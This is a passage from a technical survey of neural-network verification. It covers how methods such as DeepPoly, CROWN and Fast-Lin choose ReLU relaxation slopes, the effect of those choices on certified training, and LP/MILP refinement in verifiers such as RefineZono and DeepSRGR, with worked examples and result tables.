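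For example, let one layer compute p = a, q = b and y = a + b from positive inputs, and let the next compute y − p − q. Back-substitution cancels all the terms and returns the bounds [0, 0], which are correct for real arithmetic. But if the network computes with three significant digits, then for a = 1 and b = 0.001 it rounds y to 1 and outputs −0.001, which is outside the bounds. To cover the network as it actually runs, an implementation has to widen the bounds to allow for each of the network's own rounding errors.

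## Choosing the slope of the lower bound, 2018 to 2026

Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly all bound an unstable ReLU from above with the same line, the top edge of Ehlers's triangle. They differ in the slope λ of the lower line, λ·x. The soundness proof holds for every λ from 0 to 1, so the choice within that range affects only how tight the bounds are. The line rises above the ReLU for negative inputs if λ is negative, and for positive inputs if λ exceeds 1.

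The early methods set the slope λ with a fixed formula that considers one neuron at a time. A slope that is optimal for a single neuron can still leave the bounds on the network's output too loose to prove the property.

### Two rules for a single neuron

Let x range over [l, u] with l < 0 < u. The gap between the ReLU and the line λ·x is −λ·x when x is negative and (1 − λ)·x when x is positive. It is therefore largest at one of the ends, where it equals −λ·l or (1 − λ)·u. A steeper line has a larger gap at l and a smaller one at u, so the maximum gap is smallest when the two are equal:

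−λ·l = (1 − λ)·u, which gives λ = u/(u − l).

Fast-Lin and Neurify use this slope. The gap at both ends is then −l·u/(u − l).

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* proves in its appendix that no other linear lower bound has a smaller maximum gap, even one that misses the origin. Suppose a line is below the ReLU by m₁ at l and by m₂ at u. Its height at 0 is then (−u·m₁ − l·(u − m₂))/(u − l). The ReLU is 0 there, so this height cannot be positive, which means u·m₁ − l·m₂ must be at least −l·u. That is impossible if m₁ and m₂ are both smaller than −l·u/(u − l).

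DeepPoly and CROWN instead minimise the area between the upper and lower lines. The area under a straight line is the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint, (l + u)/2. At that point the upper line has height u/2 and the lower line has height λ·(l + u)/2, so the area between them is

(u − l)·(u − λ·(l + u))/2.

This expression is linear in λ, so it is smallest at λ = 0 or λ = 1. If u > −l, the midpoint is positive and λ = 1 gives the smaller area, −l·(u − l)/2. If u < −l, the midpoint is negative and λ = 0 gives the smaller area, u·(u − l)/2. If u = −l, the midpoint is 0 and every slope gives the same area. Singh and colleagues use λ = 0 in that case, so DeepPoly's rule is λ = 0 when u ≤ −l and λ = 1 otherwise.

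For a ReLU whose input ranges over [−1, 3], the two rules give 0.75 and 1. The table includes λ = 0 for comparison.

| Lower slope λ | Largest gap to the ReLU | Area between the lines | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.75, least maximum gap | 0.75 | 3 | −0.75 |
| 1, least area | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Each slope is best in one column. The area rule makes the lower line as high as possible at the midpoint of the interval, while the other rule limits the error at the worst point. Neither rule depends on which point of the interval matters for the property.

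### The best slope depends on the expression

When back-substitution computes a lower bound, it uses a neuron's lower line only if the neuron's combined coefficient is positive. A larger λ then tightens the bound if the neuron's input is positive at the point where the whole expression reaches its minimum, and loosens it if the input is negative there. That point depends on the weights in later layers and on the property, and the two rules use neither.

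The neuron x5 = ReLU(x3) from the small network shows how much the choice of slope can matter. Its input x3 ranges over [−2, 2], so every slope gives a relaxation with the same area. The table gives the lower bounds on three expressions that contain x5. A network can form the last two by passing x3 forward through an always-active neuron, such as ReLU(x3 + 2).

| Expression | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | True minimum |
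|---|---|---|---|---|
| x5 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| x5 − 0.5·x3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| x5 − x3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Each expression can be bounded exactly, but each needs a different slope. In the middle row, the best slope lies strictly between 0 and 1, while the area rule only chooses 0 or 1. The slope u/(u − l), which is 0.5 here, is a compromise that is off by at most 1, while slopes 0 and 1 can be off by 2.

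*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of least-area relaxations in general. It describes them as locally optimal and notes that they may not give the tightest output bound that linear relaxations allow.

### A tie that decides the proof

In the small network, the areas tie at both x3 and x4. If both ReLUs get the same lower slope λ, then x7 = x5 + x6 is at least λ·x3 + λ·x4 = 2λ·x1, so its lower bound is −2λ. The upper bound on x7 is 3 for any λ. The difference between the outputs is x9 + 1, where x9 = ReLU(x7), so the proof depends on the lower bound on x9.

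| Slope at x3 and x4 | Bounds on x7 | Slope at x7 | Lower bound on x11 − x12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 3] | not needed | 1 |
| 0.5, from u/(u − l) | [−1, 3] | 0.75, from u/(u − l) | 0.25 |
| 1 | [−2, 3] | 1, from the area rule | −1 |
| 1 | [−2, 3] | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows repeat the earlier results for DeepPoly, Fast-Lin and CROWN. In the appendix to *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) work through the first layers of the same network with Fast-Lin's slope and obtain the same bounds on x7.

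The last row shows that the slope at x7 also contributes to the failure. Even with slope 1 at both x3 and x4, the analysis could prove the property by using slope 0 at x7. The area rule chooses 1 there because the interval [−2, 3] extends further above zero than below it. But the true value of x7 is never negative, so the part of the interval below zero comes entirely from earlier relaxation errors. With λ = 1, those errors pass straight through to the output.

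### Narrower inputs can give looser bounds

Under DeepPoly's area rule, tightening the bounds on a ReLU's input can loosen the lower bound on its output. For an input in [−2, 2], DeepPoly uses λ = 0, which gives a relaxation with area 4 and an output lower bound of 0. If the input narrows to [−1, 2], the area is 3 with λ = 0 and 1.5 with λ = 1, so DeepPoly switches to λ = 1 and the output's lower bound falls to −1.

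The same switch can make a proof fail. DeepPoly proves the small network's property when x1 and x2 both range over [−1, 1]. If x1 is limited to [−0.9, 1] instead, x3 and x4 both range over [−1.9, 2], so the area rule chooses slope 1 for each. Then x7 is at least 2·x1, which can be as low as −1.8, and at most about 2.97. The rule chooses slope 1 again at x7, and the lower bound on the output difference is −0.8. DeepPoly therefore fails to prove the property on the smaller box, even though that box lies inside the original one. It continues to fail until the lower limit of x1 rises above −0.5.

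This cannot happen with a fixed λ. On a narrower interval, the new upper line lies below the old one and the lower line does not change, so the new relaxation lies inside the old one. The same holds when a neuron becomes stable. Each layer therefore passes the next layer bounds at least as tight as before.

The slope u/(u − l) does not have this guarantee either. Narrowing [−2, 2] to [−2, 1] reduces it from 1/2 to 1/3, which lowers the line at x = 1 from 0.5 to about 0.33. But this slope changes gradually with l and u, whereas the area rule's slope jumps.

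A verifier that splits a region into smaller ones can avoid the problem by keeping the old bound whenever the new one is worse. Both bounds are sound, since a bound that holds on the larger region also holds on every part of it.

### Which rule is tighter on trained networks

These examples don't show how often such cases occur. Jovanović and colleagues provide a broader comparison by applying full back-substitution with both slope rules, under the names DeepZ and CROWN. Both methods also use the same upper line, so any difference in the results comes from the lower slope.

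Jovanović and colleagues tested six networks for MNIST, one for CIFAR-10 and one for FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. Four of the eight had ordinary training and four had adversarial training, which uses altered images that an attack has found to be difficult. For each network, they measured the share of test images that each method could certify at each of 100 radii, and used the area under the resulting curve as a tightness score.

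The area rule scored 5% to 12% higher on all eight networks. This gain is consistent but small compared with the benefit of keeping linear expressions at all. With either slope rule, the score was at least four times that of plain interval arithmetic on every network.

None of the eight networks had undergone certified training, such as DiffAI, which uses a verifier's bounds to train the network. DeepZ proved more images than DeepPoly only on DiffAI networks, so the area rule's advantage may not extend to networks trained this way.

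### Slopes in certified training

Certified training computes a worst-case loss from the bounds and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, so the choice of slope rule also depends on how the bounds change as the weights change.

Jovanović and colleagues illustrate the problem using a very small network. Its input x lies in [−1, 1], one weight w shifts the input, and the output is ReLU(x + w) + 1. The ReLU's input ranges over [w − 1, w + 1]. For w between −1 and 0, the area rule sets λ = 0, and the output's lower bound is 1. When w exceeds 0, the rule switches to λ = 1 and the lower bound becomes w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 at w = 0, and the gradient on either side does not reflect this jump.

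With λ = u/(u − l), the lower bound is (1 + w²)/2, which passes smoothly through 0.5 at w = 0. Jovanović and colleagues prove that this rule gives bounds continuous in the weights. The slope approaches 1 as l approaches 0, and it approaches 0 as u approaches 0, so the relaxation approaches the exact expression as the ReLU becomes stable. Plain interval bounds are also continuous, but ReluVal's symbolic intervals are not, because ReluVal switches from constants to an exact equation when l reaches 0.

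The same work compares these methods in training, certifying each network with the same bounds used to train it. The table gives the percentage of test images certified as robust. The radius is 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Bounds | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | FashionMNIST, fully connected | FashionMNIST, convolutional | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
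|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| ReluVal's symbolic intervals | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| Slope u/(u − l) | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| Area rule | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

Plain intervals are the loosest of the four but give the best result in every column, which is the paradox in the paper's title. The area rule is tighter than u/(u − l) on networks with ordinary training, yet it does worse in four of the five settings where both could run. Another method, which uses plain intervals for the hidden layers and the area rule in one final back-substitution, beats plain intervals only on the fully connected FashionMNIST network, by 41.1% to 40.4%.

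The slope u/(u − l) is continuous and still performs worse than plain intervals, so discontinuity cannot be the whole explanation. Jovanović and colleagues attribute the worse performance to a property they call sensitivity. When the first layer's weights move a distance δ in a fixed direction, interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. With either slope rule, the bounds are ratios of polynomials in δ, and the upper limit on their degree grows exponentially with depth. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. The paper derives only this upper limit, which is the same for both rules, so sensitivity does not explain the difference between them.

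Two further experiments test the role of discontinuity more directly, and their results are mixed:

- Fixing λ at 1 for every unstable ReLU removes the jump at u = −l but creates one at u = 0, where the ReLU becomes inactive. Using x as the lower bound for inactive ReLUs as well makes the bounds continuous, but much looser. Both versions trained worse than the area rule.
- Jovanović and colleagues also loosened plain intervals artificially, either by a constant amount or by an amount that jumps as the weights change. The jumping version was always at least as tight. In one setting, the constant version certified 80.0% of MNIST images. With few jumps the figure was 81.8%, and with very frequent jumps it was 57.0%, averaged over four runs.

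Frequent jumps can therefore ruin training, but removing them does not help if the bounds become too loose. Certified training can still be worth the difficulty. The best of the methods certified only 11.9% of images at radius 0.3 on an adversarially trained MNIST network, while even the worst certified 69.8% after certified training of the same architecture.

### What a fixed slope can bound exactly

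In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask whether a given continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some ReLU network for which the verifier's bounds are exact on every input box. They consider DeepPoly with the slope λ fixed at 0 for every unstable ReLU, and with λ fixed at 1.

Both versions can give exact bounds for every convex or monotone function of one input. Interval arithmetic can do so for all the monotone ones, but not for convex ones such as |x|.

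The construction for convex functions starts at the minimum and adds ReLUs that increase away from it. For |x|, this gives ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1] with λ = 0, the lower line of each ReLU is 0, so the lower bound on the sum is 0. The upper lines, 0.5·x + 0.5 and −0.5·x + 0.5, add up to 1, so the bounds match the exact range of |x|, which is [0, 1].

The bounds depend on how the network represents the function. The expression −x + 2·ReLU(x) also equals |x|, but with λ = 0 its lower bound on [−1, 1] is −1. For convex functions written as a constant plus positively weighted ReLUs, Baader and colleagues prove that only one network gives exact bounds with λ = 0. Ehlers's full triangle, which keeps both lower edges, gives exact bounds whichever way each ReLU opens, so it allows 2^(n−1) combinations of directions for n − 1 ReLUs.

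Fixing λ at 0 or at 1 gives equal power in this sense, because the identity ReLU(x) = x + ReLU(−x) converts one into the other. With λ = 1, the lower bound on the right-hand side is x + (−x) = 0, the same as the lower bound on ReLU(x) with λ = 0. This equivalence applies when a designer can choose the network, but on an already trained network the two slopes can give very different bounds.

These results also do not automatically apply to DeepPoly with its area rule, which picks the best lower line for each ReLU separately. On the interval [−1, 3], the rule chooses λ = 1 for ReLU(x) and λ = 0 for ReLU(−x), so the lower bound on their sum is x, which can be −1. Choosing λ = 0 for both gives the exact bound of 0, and so does choosing λ = 1 for both, because the two lower lines cancel.

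With two inputs, no choice of λ is enough to guarantee exact bounds. Baader and colleagues give the example of the maximum of x and y, which a network can compute as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both lie in [0, 1], the ReLU's input ranges over [−1, 1], and its upper line is 0.5·(x − y) + 0.5. Adding y gives an upper bound of 0.5·x + 0.5·y + 0.5 on the whole expression, whatever the value of λ. This bound reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1.

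A different network would not solve the problem, because Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network can compute the maximum of x and y and have exact bounds under Ehlers's triangle on every box. Near some point on the line x = y, every ReLU in the network either switches state exactly on that line or does not switch at all. They can therefore replace the whole network there with a single ReLU of x − y plus a linear term, without loosening the bounds. After rescaling, this gives the earlier expression with the upper bound of 1.5.

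The function itself is easy to bound exactly because the maximum never decreases as x or y grows, so its extreme values are at two corners of the box. Relaxing each ReLU separately causes the difficulty, and tuning the slopes cannot remove it. The small network has the same problem at x7, where the upper bound is 3 for every λ although the true maximum is 2.

### Trying several slopes and optimising them

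Since every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, a verifier can try several. Multi-path back-propagation (MpBP) runs back-substitution with several slope choices and keeps the best bound. In the small network, a verifier that tries both λ = 0 everywhere and λ = 1 everywhere proves the property. This would also fix the failures on the smaller box and on |x|.

Each extra choice of slopes requires another round of back-substitution, and n unstable ReLUs allow 2^n choices even if every slope is limited to 0 or 1. Trying all of them can still miss the best bound. For x5 − 0.5·x3, slopes of 0 and 1 both give −1, while λ = 0.5 gives the exact answer, 0.

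Later verifiers treat the slopes as parameters and optimise them with gradient methods to tighten the bound for each property. Kern and colleagues describe this as the approach of α-CROWN and its successors. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) builds on a verifier of this kind, with an optimisable lower slope in [0, 1] for each unstable ReLU.

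ReLUs suit this approach because the line λ·x stays below the ReLU for every slope in the range. With most other activation functions, changing the slope also requires moving the line up or down to keep it sound. Kern and colleagues handle this with a method called SLiR. For an activation function f and an upper line of slope m, it sets the line's constant term to

b = max (f(x) − m·x) over all x in [l, u],

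which is the smallest value that keeps the line above f. A lower line uses the minimum instead. For sigmoid and tanh, the extreme value must occur at an end of the interval or where the curve itself has slope m, so SLiR needs to check only a few points. For functions without a formula for those points, it encloses the curve between two piecewise linear functions before the optimisation starts, then works with these instead. Kern and colleagues report that SLiR verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as existing methods.

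## Tightening the bounds with linear and integer programming, 2019 to 2021

Back-substitution finds the best bound that DeepPoly's stored constraints allow, but those constraints replace the two lower edges of Ehlers's triangle with a single line. A linear program can keep both edges, and an integer program can describe each ReLU exactly. Both need a solver, which is far slower than back-substitution, so work from 2019 to 2021 focused on where to use the solver.

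### The linear program for one neuron

To bound a pre-activation x_i, the LP has a variable for every input and for every pre-activation and ReLU output that x_i depends on. The verifier minimises x_i to find l_i and maximises it to find u_i, subject to these constraints:

- Each input x_k satisfies l_k ≤ x_k ≤ u_k.
- Each weighted sum, including x_i itself, equals its expression b + Σ w_k·x_k.
- Each ReLU with input x and output y satisfies y = x if it is always active and y = 0 if it is always inactive. If it is unstable, it satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l).

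A layer of p neurons takes 2p linear programs, and the verifier solves them layer by layer from the input.

Adding (1 − λ) times y ≥ 0 to λ times y ≥ x gives y ≥ λ·x, so every lower line that DeepPoly could choose follows from the triangle. With the same l and u, the LP is therefore at least as tight as back-substitution with any slopes. In the previous section, the bounds on x5, x5 − 0.5·x3 and x5 − x3 each needed a different slope. The LP finds the exact minimum of 0 for all three.

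### The integer program

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) removes the remaining error by giving each unstable ReLU a binary variable a, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. The usual constraints are

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ x − l·(1 − a).

With a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ x, so y = x, and y ≥ 0 rules out negative x. With a = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ x rules out positive x. These are the two pieces of the ReLU, so the MILP gives the true smallest and largest values of x_i.

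Tight bounds l and u still save time, although the search can take exponentially long even with them. They show which ReLUs are stable and need no binary variable, and they give the solver a better starting point. Solvers usually begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a from the last two constraints then gives y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l), the top edge of Ehlers's triangle, which shrinks as the bounds tighten. The LP is thus the MILP without the requirement that a be a whole number.

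On the small network's full box, the LP gives the same bounds as DeepPoly because DeepPoly's slopes happen to be the right ones. On the smaller box, with x1 in [−0.9, 1] and x2 in [−1, 1], the two methods give different bounds, and DeepPoly's area rule makes its proof fail.

| Quantity | DeepPoly | LP | MILP (true range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x7 | [−1.8, 2.97] | [0, 2.97] | [0, 2] |
| x11 − x12, as one expression | [−0.8, 3.97] | [1, 3.97] | [1, 3] |

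The second lower edge is enough to restore the proof. Only the MILP corrects the upper bound on x7.

### RefineZono: exact bounds early, cheaper bounds later

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, combined both programs with fast approximate bounds in a verifier called RefineZono. It starts from the zonotope bounds of DeepZ, not from DeepPoly, and processes the network layer by layer:

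1. It computes DeepZ's bounds for the layer's pre-activations.
2. In early layers, it tightens selected bounds with an MILP that covers the network up to that layer.
3. In later layers, where the MILP has become too slow, it uses the LP.
4. It relaxes the layer's ReLUs with the tightened bounds and moves on.

The first layer needs no solver because its zonotope bounds are already exact. RefineZono can also leave the last layers unrefined, and their bounds will still be tighter because they are computed from the refined bounds of earlier layers.

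The paper's example has inputs x1 and x2 in [0, 1]. The first layer computes x1 + x2, which is never negative, and x1 − x2, which feeds an unstable ReLU. The next layer computes s + 1 and s − 1, where s is the first ReLU output minus the second. DeepZ places these values in [0.5, 3] and [−1.5, 1], and the MILP raises the lower bounds to their true values, 1 and −1. The ranges of the two final outputs still overlap, but an LP for each output then shows that the first is at least 3.25 and the second at most 3, which proves that the first is always larger.

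DeepZ alone cannot prove this, even when it bounds the difference directly, because its lower bound is −0.45. DeepPoly can prove it without a solver, with a lower bound of 0.75, so the example illustrates how refinement works but does not show that DeepPoly needs it.

#### Time limits and the order of neurons

An MILP solver that runs out of time can still return a sound bound. While minimising, it keeps a lower limit on the values that the unexplored cases could reach. This limit can be used as l_i, although it is looser than the true minimum.

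RefineZono sets a time limit T for its most important neurons, then gives a second group a limit of β times the average time the first group's neurons took. For the fully connected MNIST networks, Singh and colleagues set T to one second and β to 0.5, and used MILPs in layers two to four and LPs in later layers.

To choose the neurons, RefineZono first discards those that DeepZ has shown are never positive, since their ReLUs always output zero. It ranks the rest, largest first, by the width of their interval and separately by the sum of the absolute weights on their outgoing connections. It then adds the two ranks and starts with the smallest total, which favours neurons whose values are uncertain and strongly affect the next layer.

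The ranking seems to have only a modest effect. When Singh and colleagues reversed it on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons each, the running time barely changed and RefineZono verified two fewer images.

#### Results and running times

The experiments used the correctly classified images among the first 100 in each test set. The table shows seven of the ten networks, with average times per image.

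| Network | ε | DeepZ, proved | DeepPoly, proved | RefineZono, proved | DeepPoly (s) | RefineZono (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100, DiffAI | 0.07 | 38% | 53% | 53% | 0.3 | 381 |
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 0.02 | 31% | 47% | 67% | 0.2 | 194 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 12% | 30% | 38% | 0.9 | 826 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.12 | 7% | 13% | 21% | 6 | 748 |
| MNIST, ConvBig, DiffAI | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 80% | 61 | 193 |
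| MNIST, ConvSuper, DiffAI | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 400 | 665 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 100 | 0.0012 | 31% | 46% | 46% | 0.6 | 765 |

RefineZono verified more images than DeepPoly on six of the ten networks and the same number on the other four. On the fully connected networks, it took roughly 800 to 1,300 times as long. In two rows of the table, minutes of solver time only made up for starting from DeepZ's relaxation, which is looser than DeepPoly's. This is a good reason to start from DeepPoly instead.

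Network size is a poor predictor of running time. ConvBig has almost ten times as many neurons as ConvSmall, but RefineZono analysed it in about a quarter of the time. Training for robustness had left ConvBig with few neurons that needed refining, and those were easier for the solver. On the convolutional networks, RefineZono refined only the fully connected layers, because the convolutional layers had too many candidate neurons.

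RefineZono can also act as a complete verifier. If the approximate bounds fail, it encodes the whole network as an MILP and checks whether a wrong class can score at least as high as the right one. On an MNIST network with three layers of 50 neurons, this took 28 seconds per image on average with initial bounds from zonotopes, compared with 123 seconds with bounds from interval arithmetic and 35 with bounds from LPs. The LP bounds were tighter than the zonotope bounds but took too long to compute.

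To check the ACAS Xu property that a nearby intruder should trigger "strong left", RefineZono split the input box into 6,300 pieces and finished in 227 seconds, compared with Neurify's published time of 921 seconds.

### RefinePoly

Singh and colleagues pointed out that their scheme would also work with DeepPoly, whose ReLU relaxation depends on l and u in the same way. ETH Zurich's ERAN analyser includes this combination as RefinePoly. By default, each LP and each MILP has a time limit of one second, so ERAN can prove more properties on a faster processor with the same settings. For convolutional networks, the documentation recommends encoding only the last one or two linear layers exactly.

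The published results do not show how much the solver adds to DeepPoly. ERAN's documentation reports that RefinePoly proved robustness for 690 of 972 MNIST images (71%) on a network with six layers of 200 neurons at ε = 0.015. RefineZono had proved it for 39% on what appears to be the same network. However, RefinePoly also used PRIMA's constraints on groups of neurons, which improve precision in a different way.

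### DeepSRGR: tightening bounds only where the property could fail

RefineZono computes bounds that hold on the whole input box. DeepSRGR, the verifier that Yang, Li and colleagues present in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2021), assumes that the property is violated, computes bounds that would then have to hold, and tries to derive a contradiction.

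Let y_c be the output for the correct class and y_t the output for a wrong class that DeepPoly could not rule out. DeepSRGR proceeds as follows:

1. It collects the linear constraints from DeepPoly's analysis, using both lower edges of each triangle, and adds the negated property, y_c − y_t ≤ 0. The points that satisfy all of these form a region that would contain any violation. The region is spurious if it contains points but no real violation.
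2. It asks an LP solver whether the region is empty. If so, class t is ruled out.
3. Otherwise, it minimises and maximises every input and every unstable pre-activation over the region.
4. It runs DeepPoly again with the new bounds. If the lower bound on y_c − y_t is now positive, class t is ruled out. If not, it returns to the first step, for at most five rounds.

DeepSRGR repeats this for every remaining wrong class, starting with those that DeepPoly came closest to excluding. After ruling out a class, it adds y_c ≥ y_t to the constraints for the rest, which shrinks their regions.

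#### An example

Take a network with inputs x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] and outputs y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2.5). The property is y2 > y1. The second ReLU is always active. The first is unstable, with a pre-activation x3 = x1 − x2 in [−2, 2], so DeepPoly uses y1 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1. This gives

y2 − y1 ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5,

which can be as low as −0.5, so the proof fails. An ordinary LP gives −0.5 as well, because only the upper edge of the triangle matters here.

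Now suppose that y2 − y1 ≤ 0. The inequality above then requires x1 + 3·x2 ≤ −3, which only a small corner of the box satisfies. In that corner, x1 lies in [−1, 0], x2 in [−1, −2/3] and x3 in [−1/3, 1]. The upper line for the ReLU drops to 0.75·x3 + 0.25, and DeepPoly's second run gives

y2 − y1 ≥ 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 + 2.25 ≥ 0.25.

This contradicts the assumption, so the property holds. Over the original box, x3 reaches both −2 and 2, so the range [−1/3, 1] is not a valid bound there, and a method that computes bounds for the whole box could not have found it.

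#### Why an empty region proves the property

An input in the box is a violation if the network gives y_c ≤ y_t on it. The proof shows that the neuron values for every violation stay inside the region after every round.

DeepPoly is sound, so in the first round its constraints hold for every input in the box. A violation also satisfies y_c − y_t ≤ 0 by definition, so its values lie in the region.

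Suppose that at the start of some round the region contains the neuron values at every violation. The new l and u are a neuron's smallest and largest values over that region, so they enclose its value at every violation. A triangle drawn from l and u contains the ReLU's graph between them, so the new constraints also hold at every violation, and the next region still contains the values.

If the region becomes empty, there are no violations, so y_c > y_t on the whole box. A positive lower bound on y_c − y_t from DeepPoly also makes the region empty, because every point in the region must satisfy y_c − y_t ≤ 0. If the region never becomes empty, DeepSRGR returns "unknown".

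The solver's bounds can be narrower than those the stored expressions imply, which would break DeepPoly's invariant. Yang and colleagues therefore include the concrete bounds in the definition of γ, as Singh, Sarita and colleagues later did.

The area rule can make the slopes jump, which can keep the rounds from making steady progress. Yang and colleagues prove that the sequence of regions converges if the slopes eventually stop changing. Otherwise, it can keep moving between a finite number of limits.

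#### Gains and cost

In an earlier version of the paper from 2020, Yang and colleagues tested 50 MNIST images on each of four networks, at radii they considered very challenging.

| Network | ε | DeepPoly, proved | DeepSRGR, proved | DeepSRGR, average (s) | DeepSRGR, longest (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 781 | 3,384 |
| 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 1,689 | 7,508 |
| 6 × 200 | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 6,178 | 23,157 |
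| 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 8,960 | 61,760 |

DeepSRGR raised the total from 72 proofs to 127, but checking an image on the largest network took two and a half hours on average and up to 17 hours. The program ran up to 96 processes at once, but it was a Python prototype with an open-source solver, so a better implementation would have been faster. In these runs, DeepSRGR also took a shortcut that the 2021 version omits, searching only for points where the two highest outputs are equal. If the network misclassifies any point in the box, such a tie must occur somewhere between that point and the original image.

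The results are not directly comparable with RefineZono's. Both papers include a 9 × 200 network at ε = 0.015, but DeepPoly verified half of the images in one paper and 30% in the other, so the networks or the images must differ in difficulty.

A second experiment measured the largest radius that each verifier could prove for three images on each of seven networks. DeepSRGR's radius was about 10% to 38% larger than DeepPoly's. The gain was greatest on the smallest networks and only 10% to 12% on the network with nine layers of 200 neurons.

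Yang and colleagues report that DeepSRGR needed 2.875 rounds on average to rule out a region. Raising the limit from five rounds to 20 let it prove only two of the 15 images it had failed to prove on the 3 × 100 network, and raising the limit to 50 added no more. Repeated LPs eventually stop improving the bounds because they still relax each ReLU separately.

DeepSRGR can also give an upper bound on the proportion of inputs that violate a property. When it cannot show that a region is empty, the shrunken input box still contains every violation, so the bound is the box's share of the original volume. On ACAS Xu networks, this bound was at most half of DeepPoly's in more than 90% of cases, and less than a tenth of it in more than 75%.

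### Where the solver calls go

RefineZono's bounds hold for every input in the box, so it computes them once and reuses them when checking each incorrect class. For a network with nine hidden layers of 200 neurons and no refinement in the first layer, it makes at most 3,200 solver calls, many of them MILPs with a strict time limit.

DeepSRGR has to start again for each wrong class, since its bounds hold only where that class would win. It solves only LPs but needs far more of them. For one image on its 9 × 200 network, DeepPoly left 987 unstable ReLUs. With two LPs for each of these and for each of the 784 pixels, the first round takes about 3,500 LPs. DeepSRGR ran 29 rounds across nine wrong classes, or up to about 100,000 LPs. But the negated property lets it narrow even the input bounds, which RefineZono never does.

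Neurify used its solver differently again, to look for violations at the output.

All of these gains come with a weaker soundness guarantee than DeepPoly's. ETH Zurich describes ERAN as sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for the LP and MILP solver in RefineZono and RefinePoly. Such solvers allow small errors in their constraints and results, so a reported minimum can be slightly above the true minimum, and so not a valid lower bound. DeepSRGR does not account for rounding errors anywhere, including in its own version of DeepPoly, because Yang and colleagues found that sound linear programming was too slow for their experiments.

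### Later uses of the two ideas

Zhong, Ta and Khoo's *ARENA* rewrote DeepSRGR in C and reduced its repeated work by ruling out several wrong classes at once. An LP cannot express "class 2 or class 3 wins", because the points that satisfy it may not form a convex shape, so ARENA computes the smallest convex shape that contains both cases. This is less precise but saves a round of LPs. In the paper's example, the lower bound on the correct class's lead over class 2 is 0.7 when ARENA considers class 2 alone and 0.2 when it considers both classes. Either bound rules out class 2 because it is positive.

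ARENA also adds PRIMA's group constraints and tests the solver's solutions as possible counterexamples. On ten networks, it settled 15.8% more images than DeepSRGR on average, in similar or less time. Some of that gain comes from counterexamples, which DeepSRGR does not look for. On seven of the networks, ARENA settled 79.3% as many images as α,β-CROWN, a much faster GPU verifier.

*Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (2022) applies similar reasoning to neural networks that assign computing jobs. Its backward pass starts from the negated property and tightens each neuron's bounds with two linear programs. If a neuron's backward range does not overlap its forward range, the property holds.

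Other methods keep the output constraint but avoid the solver. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) gives the constraint an adjustable multiplier and tightens the bounds by gradient ascent, using standard deep-learning software. The output constraint makes the bounds in early layers depend on later ones, so the method tightens all the layers repeatedly instead of making a single pass from input to output.

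In 2026, Li and colleagues considered using an LP to find the spurious counterexamples that guide their verifier's case splits. An LP would find the exact minimum of the relaxed network, but LP solvers typically run on the CPU. They instead chose the point that minimises the linear lower bound the verifier has already computed by back-substitution.

Solvers remain useful when the input region is not a box. *Fit-LRP* (2026) verifies properties over unions of polyhedra, such as the positions and velocities of a spacecraft approaching a dock, excluding the dock. Replacing such a region with boxes loosens the final bound, so Fit-LRP uses an LP to find the extreme value of the linear bound on each polyhedron. These LPs are fast, and the solver can save time by starting from the solution for a neighbouring polyhedron.

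## The cost of back-substitution and its move to GPUs, 2019 to 2025

Back-substitution needs no solver, but it becomes slow on large networks because it starts again from every layer. In a ten-layer network, the expressions of the tenth layer pass back through nine others, and those of the ninth through eight. DeepPoly took minutes per image on the largest convolutional networks of 2019, which had only six layers. Later work shortens the substitution or moves it to graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of similar calculations at once.

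### Counting the operations

In a dense network with L layers of n neurons, every neuron depends on all n neurons in the layer before. To bound one neuron, DeepPoly starts with an expression that has n coefficients and passes it back through the earlier layers. Passing it through a layer of ReLUs takes about n multiplications, because each ReLU has one input. Passing it through a layer of weighted sums takes n², because each of the n neurons has n weights. The expression passes through fewer than L layers of weighted sums, so bounding one neuron takes O(n²L) operations, the figure Singh and colleagues give for DeepPoly.

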